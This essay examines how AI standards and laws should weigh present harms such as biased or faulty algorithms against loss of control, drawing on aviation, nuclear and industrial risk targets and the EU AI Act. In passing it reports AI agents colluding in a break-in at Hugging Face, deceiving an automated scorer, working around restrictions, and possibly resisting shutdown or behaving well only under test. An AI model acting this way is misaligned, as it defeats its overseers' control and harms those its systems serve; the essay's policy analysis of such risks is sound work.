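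Researchers in two fields can work separately without taking anything from each other. Dentists and heart surgeons seldom write papers together, but that doesn't show that dentistry takes resources from cardiology. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the distraction argument helps keep the two fields apart, but they did not measure whether either field loses people to the other. It is more likely that the separation keeps the fields from helping each other. For example, safety researchers have developed ways to look inside a model that could help someone audit a hospital's ranking algorithm for bias, but an auditor who never meets these researchers may not know the methods exist.

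### Whether companies profit from the alarm

Companies could gain from talk of catastrophe even if budgets and public opinion stayed the same. The best-known example is Sam Altman, who, according to The Nation, proposed letting only companies with enough resources to invest in AI safety develop AI. This would have protected OpenAI from smaller rivals. He also threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union if the EU went ahead with its own regulation. This is good evidence that a company tried to get the rules it preferred, but not that lawmakers neglected present harms as a result.

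There is some evidence that catastrophe has dominated particular agendas. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle problems like bias. This division of work is reasonable if those governments and bodies do their part. Roytburg and Miller also criticise international reports on AI safety for largely neglecting bias, though they add that UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics neglect catastrophe.

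National policy gives less support to the claim. President Biden's executive order on AI came out in October 2023, after months of extinction warnings, and also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights and fake videos that same year. State officials also acted after the warnings of September 2026. Dozens of state attorneys general went to court over Character.AI a month later, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November.

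The technology industry's behaviour is hard to explain if alarm is good for business. The heads of most of the biggest technology companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have tended to dismiss or play down the risk of extinction. Much of the industry also opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. A critic could reply that companies would benefit most from endless discussion of catastrophe with no binding law about anything. Opposing the bill is consistent with that motive, so the opposition is evidence only against the idea that companies raise the alarm because they want laws about catastrophe.

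Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into steps and examined its causal claims. Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI look powerful. The researchers think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the speed of development then made people worry more about extinction. They accept that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. But executives can do that without mentioning extinction, as oil and tobacco companies have done.

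Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, once made the distraction argument but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He did not think it had held true for public opinion or for policy lobby groups. He thought safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they were unwilling to work together. His change of mind carries some weight because he still doubts many of the predictions about superintelligence.

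The evidence on policy is all from individual cases, and nobody can test which laws would have passed without the extinction warnings of 2023. Stronger evidence would be a case such as legislators removing a rule on biased lending from a draft law to make room for one on loss of control. The cases here show companies seeking influence and some international meetings giving priority to catastrophic risks, but none shows legislators dropping protection against one danger to address the other.

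### Where the hours run out

Two fields can grow at the same time if new money and people keep arriving, but a committee has limited meeting time. Coefficient Giving says its work is limited mainly by staff time, not money. In a survey of businesses reported by Stanford HAI, more named gaps in knowledge (59 percent) than budgets (48 percent) as an obstacle to responsible AI. Someone skilled at testing AI systems can help with both dangers, but can only work on one test at a time.

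Suppose a team has 400 hours to test an AI agent that will book appointments and order scans at a hospital. Setting up a record of everything the agent does would take 100 hours. People worried about either danger should want this record, because it would help the team catch both wrongly ordered scans and attempts to get around the agent's restrictions. A trial on the hospital's own patient records would take 200 hours, and a thorough attempt to provoke the agent into breaking its restrictions would take 250. After setting up the record, the team would have 300 hours left for these two tests, which together need 450.

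Some of that work might overlap. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests, such as one that checks whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups of people fairly. If a combined test saved 50 hours, the team would still be 100 hours short. It would have to delay the release, ask for more testers or cut one of the tests, and it should choose which test to cut based on the value of the extra hours.

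More hours would not remove every conflict, because improving a model in one respect can make it worse in another. Stanford HAI describes studies in which training for more privacy made models less fair, and training for more safety made them less accurate. If the hospital's agent learned to refuse any unusual request, it would be less likely to act outside its limits, but it might also refuse an urgent scan for a patient with a rare disease. The team would therefore have to repeat the trial on patient records after the safety training, even if the agent had already passed it.

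## How industry standards rank hazards and what AI standards cover

The hospital team had 300 hours left and had to choose between two tests that both seemed important. Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have made similar choices for decades, and their standards include rules for deciding which hazards deserve the most work. AI standards use much of this method but hardly any of its numbers.

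### From a proposal to a published standard

Standards bodies differ in their procedures, but most projects go through similar stages, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that tracks AI standards. Somebody proposes a standard, and the body checks that it is needed and that enough people will work on it. A group of experts then writes a draft, outsiders comment on it, and the members vote. After publication, the body reviews the text every few years and revises, confirms or withdraws it.

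At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), every member country has three months to comment and vote on a draft. ISO approves it if two thirds of the countries on the committee vote yes and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The second condition gives a say to countries that took no part in the drafting. Suppose 21 of the 30 countries on a committee vote yes and nine vote no, which meets the first condition. If 20 other countries also vote and five of them vote no, 14 of the 50 votes (28 percent) are negative, and the draft goes back to the committee.

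ISO allows three years for a project by default and two for an accelerated one, but some take longer. Winfield said in a debate reported by Robohub that he joined a British working group on robot ethics in 2011 and that its standard came out in April 2016. AI can change a lot even in three years. A three-year project that began in July 2023 would have finished in the month when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its committee would have done most of the drafting before anyone knew that agents could cooperate on that scale. Committees can partly avoid this problem by requiring a process, such as a risk assessment before every release, instead of a technique that may soon be obsolete.

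### How a voluntary document becomes binding

Winfield said that standards need "teeth", which usually come from a contract or a law. If a hospital buys software only from companies certified to a particular standard, that standard is compulsory for any company that wants to sell to the hospital.

Legislators often take the softer approach of giving companies an advantage for following a standard. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, presumes that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements if it conforms to a *harmonised standard*, which is one that the European Commission has requested, checked against the law and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A company can comply another way, but it then has to demonstrate its compliance without the presumption. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects some companies that substantially follow a risk management guide published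 by the American standards agency NIST and find their own violations through an internal review.

American law requires aircraft makers to show that dangerous failures are improbable enough. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, describes one acceptable way to do this, and makers may propose others.

### Severity sets the allowed probability

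The FAA's guidance sorts failures by how bad their effects would be. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be:

| Severity | Typical effect on passengers | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
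| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Aviation standards set no limit on how often a reading light may break, even though a broken one annoys somebody on almost every flight. A fault that could bring down the aircraft has to be a million times rarer than one that causes minor discomfort. An engineer may therefore spend a year on a failure that nobody has ever seen and no time on the reading lights. The standards also forbid any single failure, however improbable, from leading to a catastrophe, unless it could do so only in extremely rare conditions or is physically implausible.

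The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident records and a convenient assumption. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of accidents, or four in every 10 million flight hours. Regulators wanted to improve on this, so they set a limit of one in every 10 million. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident and allowed each one a hundredth of that limit, or one in a billion. The FAA traces this calculation to the certification of Concorde, when British regulators found it impractical to add up the probabilities of every hazard. The FAA has kept the figures because aircraft designed with them have been acceptably safe.

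IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, bases its requirements on how much risk people will tolerate. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once every 10 years without protection, and the plant's owners will accept one overflow in 5,000 years. An automatic shut-off valve can then fail in at most one of every 500 emergencies. That puts it in the second of the standard's four *safety integrity levels*, which covers systems that fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 emergencies. For systems that work continuously, the highest level requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

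Nuclear engineers use similar targets. In 1999 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended a target for existing reactors of less than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation. For new reactors, the target was one per 100,000 years. The group wanted large releases of radioactivity to be about ten times rarer than severe core damage.

### One percent over thirty years

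Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within the next 30 years. Spread evenly, that is about one chance in 3,000 each year (0.01 ÷ 30), which safety regulators would consider very high.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the British Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for members of the public who have not chosen to take it. It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between these limits, whoever creates the risk has to reduce it until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

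Over 30 years, those two limits come to 0.3 percent and 0.003 percent. A credence of 1 percent is therefore more than three times the upper limit. A sceptic's credence of 0.1 percent is well inside the middle range, where the developer has to keep adding reasonably practicable precautions. The sceptic would need a credence below 0.003 percent, or about 1 in 33,000, to treat the danger as hardly needing further work.

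These limits concern the risk to one person. For large accidents at a single industrial site, the Health and Safety Executive has a separate limit. It regards an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if the chance of it is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. The imagined AI catastrophe is more likely than that and would kill 160 million times as many people. The aviation scale fits such a catastrophe even less well. Its most severe category, "catastrophic", starts at two deaths, so it includes both the loss of a small plane and the loss of humanity.

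Comparisons with the aviation and nuclear figures need more care because the units differ. One chance in 3,000 per year is about one in 26 million per hour, which is lower than the limit of one in 10 million per hour for all of an aircraft's systems together. But a person who flies 10 hours a year is exposed to the aircraft's risk only during those hours, for a total risk of one in a million per year. An AI catastrophe could happen at any hour of the year, so its yearly risk is more than 300 times as high.

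The nuclear target applies to each reactor. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met the target of 1 in 10,000, one would suffer severe core damage about every 23 years. Regulators can accept that partly because a containment building should keep most of the radioactivity in. The 1 in 3,000 figure for AI already covers the whole world, and nobody has built an equivalent of the containment building for an AI system that escapes human control.

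### Why a credence is not a failure rate

The comparison is flawed because 1 percent means different things in the two cases. If a manufacturer runs 1,000 valves for 10,000 hours each and two fail, the failure rate is about one in 5 million hours. A laboratory that tests the same type of valve should get a similar result, and if it doesn't, the two can look for the reason. When Hubinger says 10 percent and a sceptic says 0.1 percent, they are judging the same evidence differently and have no test to repeat.

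Even in aviation, nobody directly measures a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour. To be 95 percent sure that a failure is that rare, engineers would need about 3 billion flight hours without one, which would take a single aircraft 340,000 years. Instead, they calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If one valve fails once in 5 million hours and a second valve can do its job, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 25 trillion. This holds only if the valves fail independently. A shared design error could make both fail at once, as several Waymo cars did when they drove into the same closed lanes. Copies of one AI model that a developer relies on to watch one another could also fail together.

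The calculated figures can also be too optimistic. Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have had a core meltdown: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, well above the target of one per 10,000. These were old designs, and the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, which is another example of failures that were not independent.

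The FAA therefore restricts its numbers to "statistically controllable" hazards. Meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen anyway. For complex systems such as flight software, where nobody can test every possible state, makers may instead use *development assurance*. This means writing down what the system must do, checking that those requirements are complete, and verifying the design against them at every step. The more severe the possible failure, the more thorough this has to be. Under DO-178C, the aviation standard for software, a program whose failure could destroy the aircraft has to meet 71 objectives, and one that could cause only a minor failure has to meet 26. IEC 61508 likewise has no failure rate for software and lists methods for each level. It advises against using AI to correct faults at every level except the lowest.

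Some hazards don't fit either method. The performance of escape slides and emergency lighting in an evacuation depends on so many circumstances that no one can calculate the probability of failure. The FAA exempts this equipment from the probability rules and instead requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations.

A committee that can't agree on how likely a hazard is could do the same and let severity determine how much work a developer has to do. But if only severity mattered, any imaginable disaster would justify the strictest requirements. The FAA avoids this problem by letting an aircraft maker set aside a failure if its physics is so implausible that the regulator agrees it will never happen. Winfield's faster-than-light drive would qualify. Loss of control over AI is harder to set aside now that agents have broken into other companies' computers, although a break-in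 that lasts a few days is still far from a permanent loss of control.

Development assurance has a more serious weakness when the system is an AI model. Engineers can write down what an autopilot must do and check its program against that, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model must never do, or check its billions of parameters against such a list. A standards committee can therefore require more thorough work on more dangerous models, but it can't yet specify what work would be enough.

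### Standards for any AI system

BS 8611, the robot ethics standard that Winfield worked on, extends the idea of a hazard beyond injuries to include ethical harm. Designers identify ways a robot might, for example, deceive people or make them too dependent on it, and then reduce those risks as they would the risk of an electric shock. The guide also mentions self-learning systems that exceed their remit, which is close to misalignment. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a new edition in 2023.

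IEEE, the international engineers' association, has two standards that grew out of the same concerns. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes how a design team should find out what matters to the people a system will affect and turn this into testable requirements. If Robodebt's designers had asked a few students how their earnings varied over a year, they would probably have found the fault in the averaging before the first debt notice went out. IEEE 7001 defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for how well a system lets different groups, such as its users or accident investigators, find out why it did something. Records of why a system acted would help people investigate both a biased lending program and an agent that breaks out of a test.

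Two standards from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover how companies manage AI. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives advice on managing risk. ISO/IEC 42001, published that December, sets requirements, so an auditor can certify a company against it. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, keep records and correct problems. But the certificate covers the company's procedures, not its products. A certified company could follow its procedures carefully and still sell a sepsis model that misses two thirds of cases, if those procedures don't require a trial on each hospital's patients.

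Neither ISO standard excludes catastrophic risks, so a company that takes loss of control seriously can include it in its risk assessment. But a company can probably get certified without including it.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is also voluntary, and organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. If catastrophic risks are present, NIST advises organisations to stop developing and using the system until they can manage those risks. Its supplement on generative AI, published in July 2024, lists 12 risks, including false statements, bias and help with making weapons. NIST limited this list to risks for which there was already evidence and left out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. That rule was reasonable in 2024, but it kept the supplement from covering collusion between AI agents until there was evidence of it. A year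 later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for revising the framework, mainly to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

### A chapter that missed the final edition

In December 2016, IEEE published the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations for engineers with a chapter on highly capable AI, including superintelligence. Winfield took part in this initiative, and a few months later he called an out-of-control superintelligence a fantasy.

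The IEEE chapter warned that as systems become more capable, unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous and small defects can have very large effects. It mentioned instrumental convergence as one reason for concern. It recommended that systems accept being shut down or modified, and that review boards oversee the most ambitious projects. A board would decide in advance which events call for a special review, such as a system far exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction.

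The draft also advised engineers to think about safety early, and used the programming language C as a warning. Its designers saved memory by choosing a compact way to mark where a piece of text ends, but this made programs vulnerable to a type of attack that was still among the most common more than 40 years later. Similarly, a method of building AI that ignores safety may be very hard to replace once everybody depends on it. IEEE's view was that the system should be safe without isolation and monitoring, which should be a backup.

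The second draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, from December 2017, still had a chapter on superintelligence (outlined in Explore AI Ethics, 2017). The first full edition, published in 2019, did not. In its acknowledgements, the editors explain that they left out three committees' chapters "for timing reasons". The other two were about autonomous weapons and extended reality, so the omission is poor evidence that IEEE had decided the danger from superintelligence was imaginary. Still, the 2019 edition has chapters on well-being, personal data and law, and none on what to do when a system resists correction.

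### The European standards for the AI Act

In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards by April 2025 for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards weren't ready. Most of these rules now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from August 2028.

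The standards bodies changed their procedures in October 2025 to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explained that if countries respond well to a draft in the first round of voting, the committee can publish it without a final vote and deal with their comments in the next version. The bodies also asked for small groups of experts who were already active to finish the texts. They stopped registering new AI proposals that the Commission had not requested, even where they accepted there was demand, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee did not have time for everything, so work outside the Commission's request had to wait.

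The first result was EN 18286, which sets out how companies that provide AI systems should manage quality. The draft went out for comment in October 2025, and the bodies approved it in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes measures including those on human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard took effect under the AI Act. Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 can use a table that matches its requirements to those of the Act, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026).

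The draft standard on managing risk matters more for choosing between the two dangers. The May version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines risk by the probability and severity of a harm, as aviation does. It covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it would apply to the care algorithm, the sepsis model and a biased lending program. But it sets no numerical limit like aviation's one in a billion. Each provider has to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and support them with evidence. Two companies that sell similar hospital software could therefore accept quite different rates of missed cases and both conform.

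The draft could also cover parts of the larger danger. It requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from contact with other AI systems. After the summer of 2026, a provider would find it hard to argue that it couldn't foresee agents encouraging one another to break rules. But the draft holds providers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, which doesn't have to include experimental research. Most methods for giving an AI system the right aims are still experimental, so a provider could probably ignore them.

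A related standard, on keeping records of what AI systems do, also went out for comment in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before most of the high-risk rules start to apply. If publication is delayed by as much as the earlier work was, companies will have to comply with the law before they have the standard.

A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, was about how open the standards bodies are and the mix of experts on the committee. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The mix of experts matters more when each company sets its own limits, because the committee decides how much evidence a company needs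 to support them.

### Rules for the most capable models

None of these European standards specifically covers general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the Commission had not requested one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The Commission relies instead on a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

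The safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies have to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test their models against it and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code also lists tendencies that can make a model dangerous, including power-seeking, resistance to changes in its goals and collusion with other AI models. The list was published a year before OpenAI's agents colluded. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

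In the United States, the states have acted first. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

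New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, also takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audit is important because a company that only has to publish and follow its own plan may write one that is easy to follow.

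Unlike the aviation rules, these laws set no maximum probability. Legislators chose a severity, such as 50 deaths, but left the developer to decide how much risk is too much. The high threshold also excludes most of the harm that AI has done so far, such as a companion chatbot encouraging one teenager to harm himself. A hospital's faulty ranking program is excluded too, because it isn't a frontier model.

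Even an escape can fall outside the reporting rules. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated scorer, so it is debatable whether that clause applied.

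None of these standards, codes and laws requires an AI system to be sentient before it applies. The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content or decisions, and the draft risk standard uses the same definition. California's law covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. IEEE's 2016 draft does raise the possibility of sentient AI. Its chapter on superintelligence briefly mentions the moral weight of some AI systems as a reason for researchers to consider how they treat them, but the chapter's safety recommendations don't depend on this.

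## Proposals for what standards should put first

Suppose a committee is writing a standard for AI agents that handle benefit claims. The agent reads applications, compares reported income with tax records, asks for missing documents, and proposes payments and debts. A national agency with two million claimants wants to use one, and will buy the underlying model from a large AI company. The agent could repeat Robodebt's mistake. It could also work around its restrictions when given a task it can't complete, as OpenAI's agents did. Researchers, companies and campaigners have made four proposals for what to deal with first, and each would lead to a different draft.

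### Present harms first

*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on harms more urgent than extinction. It also supports continuing misalignment research, because studying the faults of today's models might provide clues to more distant dangers. An opinion piece in RealClearWorld (2026) argues that talk of catastrophe hinders rules for particular sectors, and gives the example of hiring software that rejects people because of their zip code.

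In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) sorts AI risks into two levels. The first covers observable risks, such as bias, job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few firms. The second covers misaligned superintelligence and AI that keeps improving itself, and he lists the current impact of both as "None observed". He wants governments to deal with the observable risks now, and thinks nobody can design rules for a superintelligence before one exists.

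A standards committee that put harms from poorly designed systems first would devote its meetings to false debts. It would require the agency to test its system on several thousand old claims, report results separately for students and casual workers, and have a person check every debt before sending a letter. For loss of control, the committee would write a short list of events that would lead it to reopen the standard.

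Waiting to address the risks of superintelligence makes sense only if there will be warning signs, and Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema* that there will be several. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence that killed everyone would soon stop working. To do without people, it would need automated mines, shipping, chip factories and power stations. Each would take years to build, and people could see this happening and intervene at every step. The researchers call these steps *checkpoints*. Until AI reaches them, they would rather focus limited attention on known problems, much as governments spend little on deflecting asteroids. They also warn that rules written for a future superintelligence can hinder work on current problems. For example, a ban on publishing models might keep outsiders from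 examining them.

The argument from checkpoints is better than simply claiming that catastrophe is improbable, because its supporters say what evidence would change their minds. But some of the evidence has already changed. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician. Since then, AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures, and a thousand agents have cooperated on a break-in without any automated mines. El Louadi's division is also less clear than it looks, because his figure for job losses, 300 million jobs "at risk", is a forecast rather than an observation.

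Checkpoints also need somebody to watch them. OpenAI's staff saw an early sign of the July break-in and let the test continue. Supporters of waiting could reply that this calls for a better trigger rather than an earlier start on superintelligence. The benefits standard could require the committee to meet within 30 days if any agent covered by the standard gets around a restriction. That would turn a vague promise to wait for evidence into a duty, but a standard can still take three years to write.

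### A stricter tier for the most capable models

Before *Noema* published the case for waiting, Stuart Russell had answered it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argued that when to start work on a danger depends on when it will arrive and how long the preparation takes. For example, if astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, we would not wait until 2068 to start preparing.

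Suppose dangerous agents are ten years away. If the necessary research takes eight years, writing the standard takes three, and adoption by companies takes two, preparation takes 13 years and should have begun three years ago. If preparation takes only four years, it can wait for six. Nobody knows when such agents will arrive or how long preparation will take, and Russell thinks this uncertainty is a reason to start early.

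Richards and colleagues also used an asteroid analogy, but their asteroid is undiscovered, while Russell's is already on a collision course. Much of the disagreement is about which asteroid AI resembles. Russell points out that companies are deliberately spending huge sums to make AI more capable. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

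Even a sceptic could accept a small early effort, because the time needed to prepare affects when to start, and how likely the risk seems affects how much to spend. But early work can prepare for the wrong kind of system. A committee that started in 2016 might have written its rules for programs that play Go. Some early advice lasts, though, such as IEEE's 2016 recommendation that systems should accept being shut down.

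People who want a separate tier for the most capable (or *frontier*) models tend to think there is little time left. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote in July 2026 that AI as capable as humans was "probably only a few short years away" (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). He proposed an American standards body like FINRA, which polices brokerage firms under government supervision and is funded by them. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of release in the United States. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on the idea together, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. A more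 conventional project began in June, when an American standards committee invited people to help write a framework for risks unique to frontier AI (ANSI, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

One argument for outside standards is that companies have not kept their own promises. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. ARI wants the federal government to define what an adequate safety plan is and to have independent assessors check it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared companies' published plans with practice in industries like nuclear power and aviation, and gave the plans low scores. One of its criteria was whether a company states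 the maximum risk it will accept.

Most developers instead set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that these thresholds stand in for the likelihood and severity of harm. They are a rough substitute, because a model that can find unknown software flaws crosses the same threshold whether it can only read one benefits database or can also send money from the national payments system.

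Other developers measure *marginal risk*, which is how much risk a model adds to some baseline, but they don't agree on the baseline. If a company always compares its new model with the last one, and each is 10 percent riskier, none looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times as high.

Some proposals would also restrict who can use the top tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would let people use frontier systems only through a hosted service that checks their identity, logs what they do and can cut them off. It also sets a capability ceiling above which nobody should build a system. A benefits agency would be an ordinary customer of such a service. The committee would remove the model examination from the agency's standard and let the agency buy only models that had passed that examination elsewhere. That makes sense, because a welfare office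 has nobody who can check a model for hidden aims.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His company competes with them, but the worry is reasonable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three policy experts compared a testing body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the firms they rated. They added that the public would not trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

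Under one proposal, only funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while companies would pay for shared testing equipment. This would help with conflicts of interest, but most people who know how to test frontier models would still work for the companies.

The tier also has two gaps. It would not have covered Robodebt's arithmetic, so ordinary faults still need their own rules. And once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run the model without a hosted service. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes graded tests before such a release, and warns against strictly scrutinizing closed models while barely scrutinizing equally capable open ones.

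### Requirements that serve both dangers

Some researchers have long thought the choice between the two dangers is a false one. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it is a mistake to separate near-term and long-term concerns about AI, because they are closely connected. A year later, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain they are and how extreme they are. A benefits agent that gets around a restriction next month fits neither label, because it is a present-day system with an immediate effect, but it is hard to say how likely that effect is or how extreme it would be.

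Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas turned this into a method in 2021, using the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people settle on a practical decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, a claimants' representative and a researcher who fears loss of control can both vote for a log of the agent's actions without discussing extinction. Roytburg and Miller see similar overlaps in research, since people who study accountability and people who study the control of advanced AI both need humans to supervise complex systems reliably.

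A committee that took this approach would begin with four requirements. The agency would have to report incidents, including near misses, to a body that warns other agencies. An independent party would have to test the agent before it was used. An official would have to be able to stop the agent within minutes, using a switch it can't reach. And one named person would have to answer for the agent's decisions, which includes checking every other case for an error once a tribunal has found it in one.

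This approach is attractive because the committee can work while its members still disagree about the probability of disaster. An opinion piece in TheWrap made a similar point after Coxon's resignation, calling the question of whether AI will kill everyone less relevant than the lack of oversight.

People can agree on a heading in a standard, such as testing or shutdown, and mean different things by it. Checking 10,000 old claims for false debts won't reveal whether an agent behaves well only when it suspects a test. An off switch that works on a faulty agent may not work on a cunning one, which has a reason to resist because it can't finish its task once it is off. A standards committee may therefore settle on the version everyone can accept, which will often be the cheapest.

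Precise wording prevents some of this. The standard could require the official, in every yearly test, to stop the agent when it has nearly finished a task and has most reason to carry on. The shared requirements also produce evidence that the other camps need. If 200 agencies report incidents for two years and no incident involves an agent evading its limits, a member worried about misaligned AI has reason to think it less likely, at least for agents like these. If 15 incidents do, the members who wanted to wait for evidence will have it.

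### Resilience and institutional reform

The requirements so far apply mainly to the agent and the people who supervise it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would have a committee look harder at everything around the agent. They expect AI to improve quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on giving models the right aims or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They want *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, to become central, and call it the most neglected defence.

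Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a "normal" technology, transformative like electricity but not a separate species. In the new essay, they and Bommasani argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. They think both sides of the AI debate neglect this. Believers in superintelligence often assume it will overcome every obstacle, while the other side treats existing institutions as fixed and tries to make the technology fit them. The three researchers also tested whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is some evidence against a sudden leap in ability, though the researchers plan to repeat the test with better models.

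For the benefits agency, resilience means being able to pay people without the agent. If one claimant in 20 has no savings, a week without payments leaves 100,000 people short of food or rent. The standard would require the agency to keep enough staff who can assess claims by hand, to practise this twice a year and to send emergency payments if the system is down for more than two days. These measures help whether the agent has crashed, been hacked by a criminal or escaped control, so the committee doesn't have to predict the cause.

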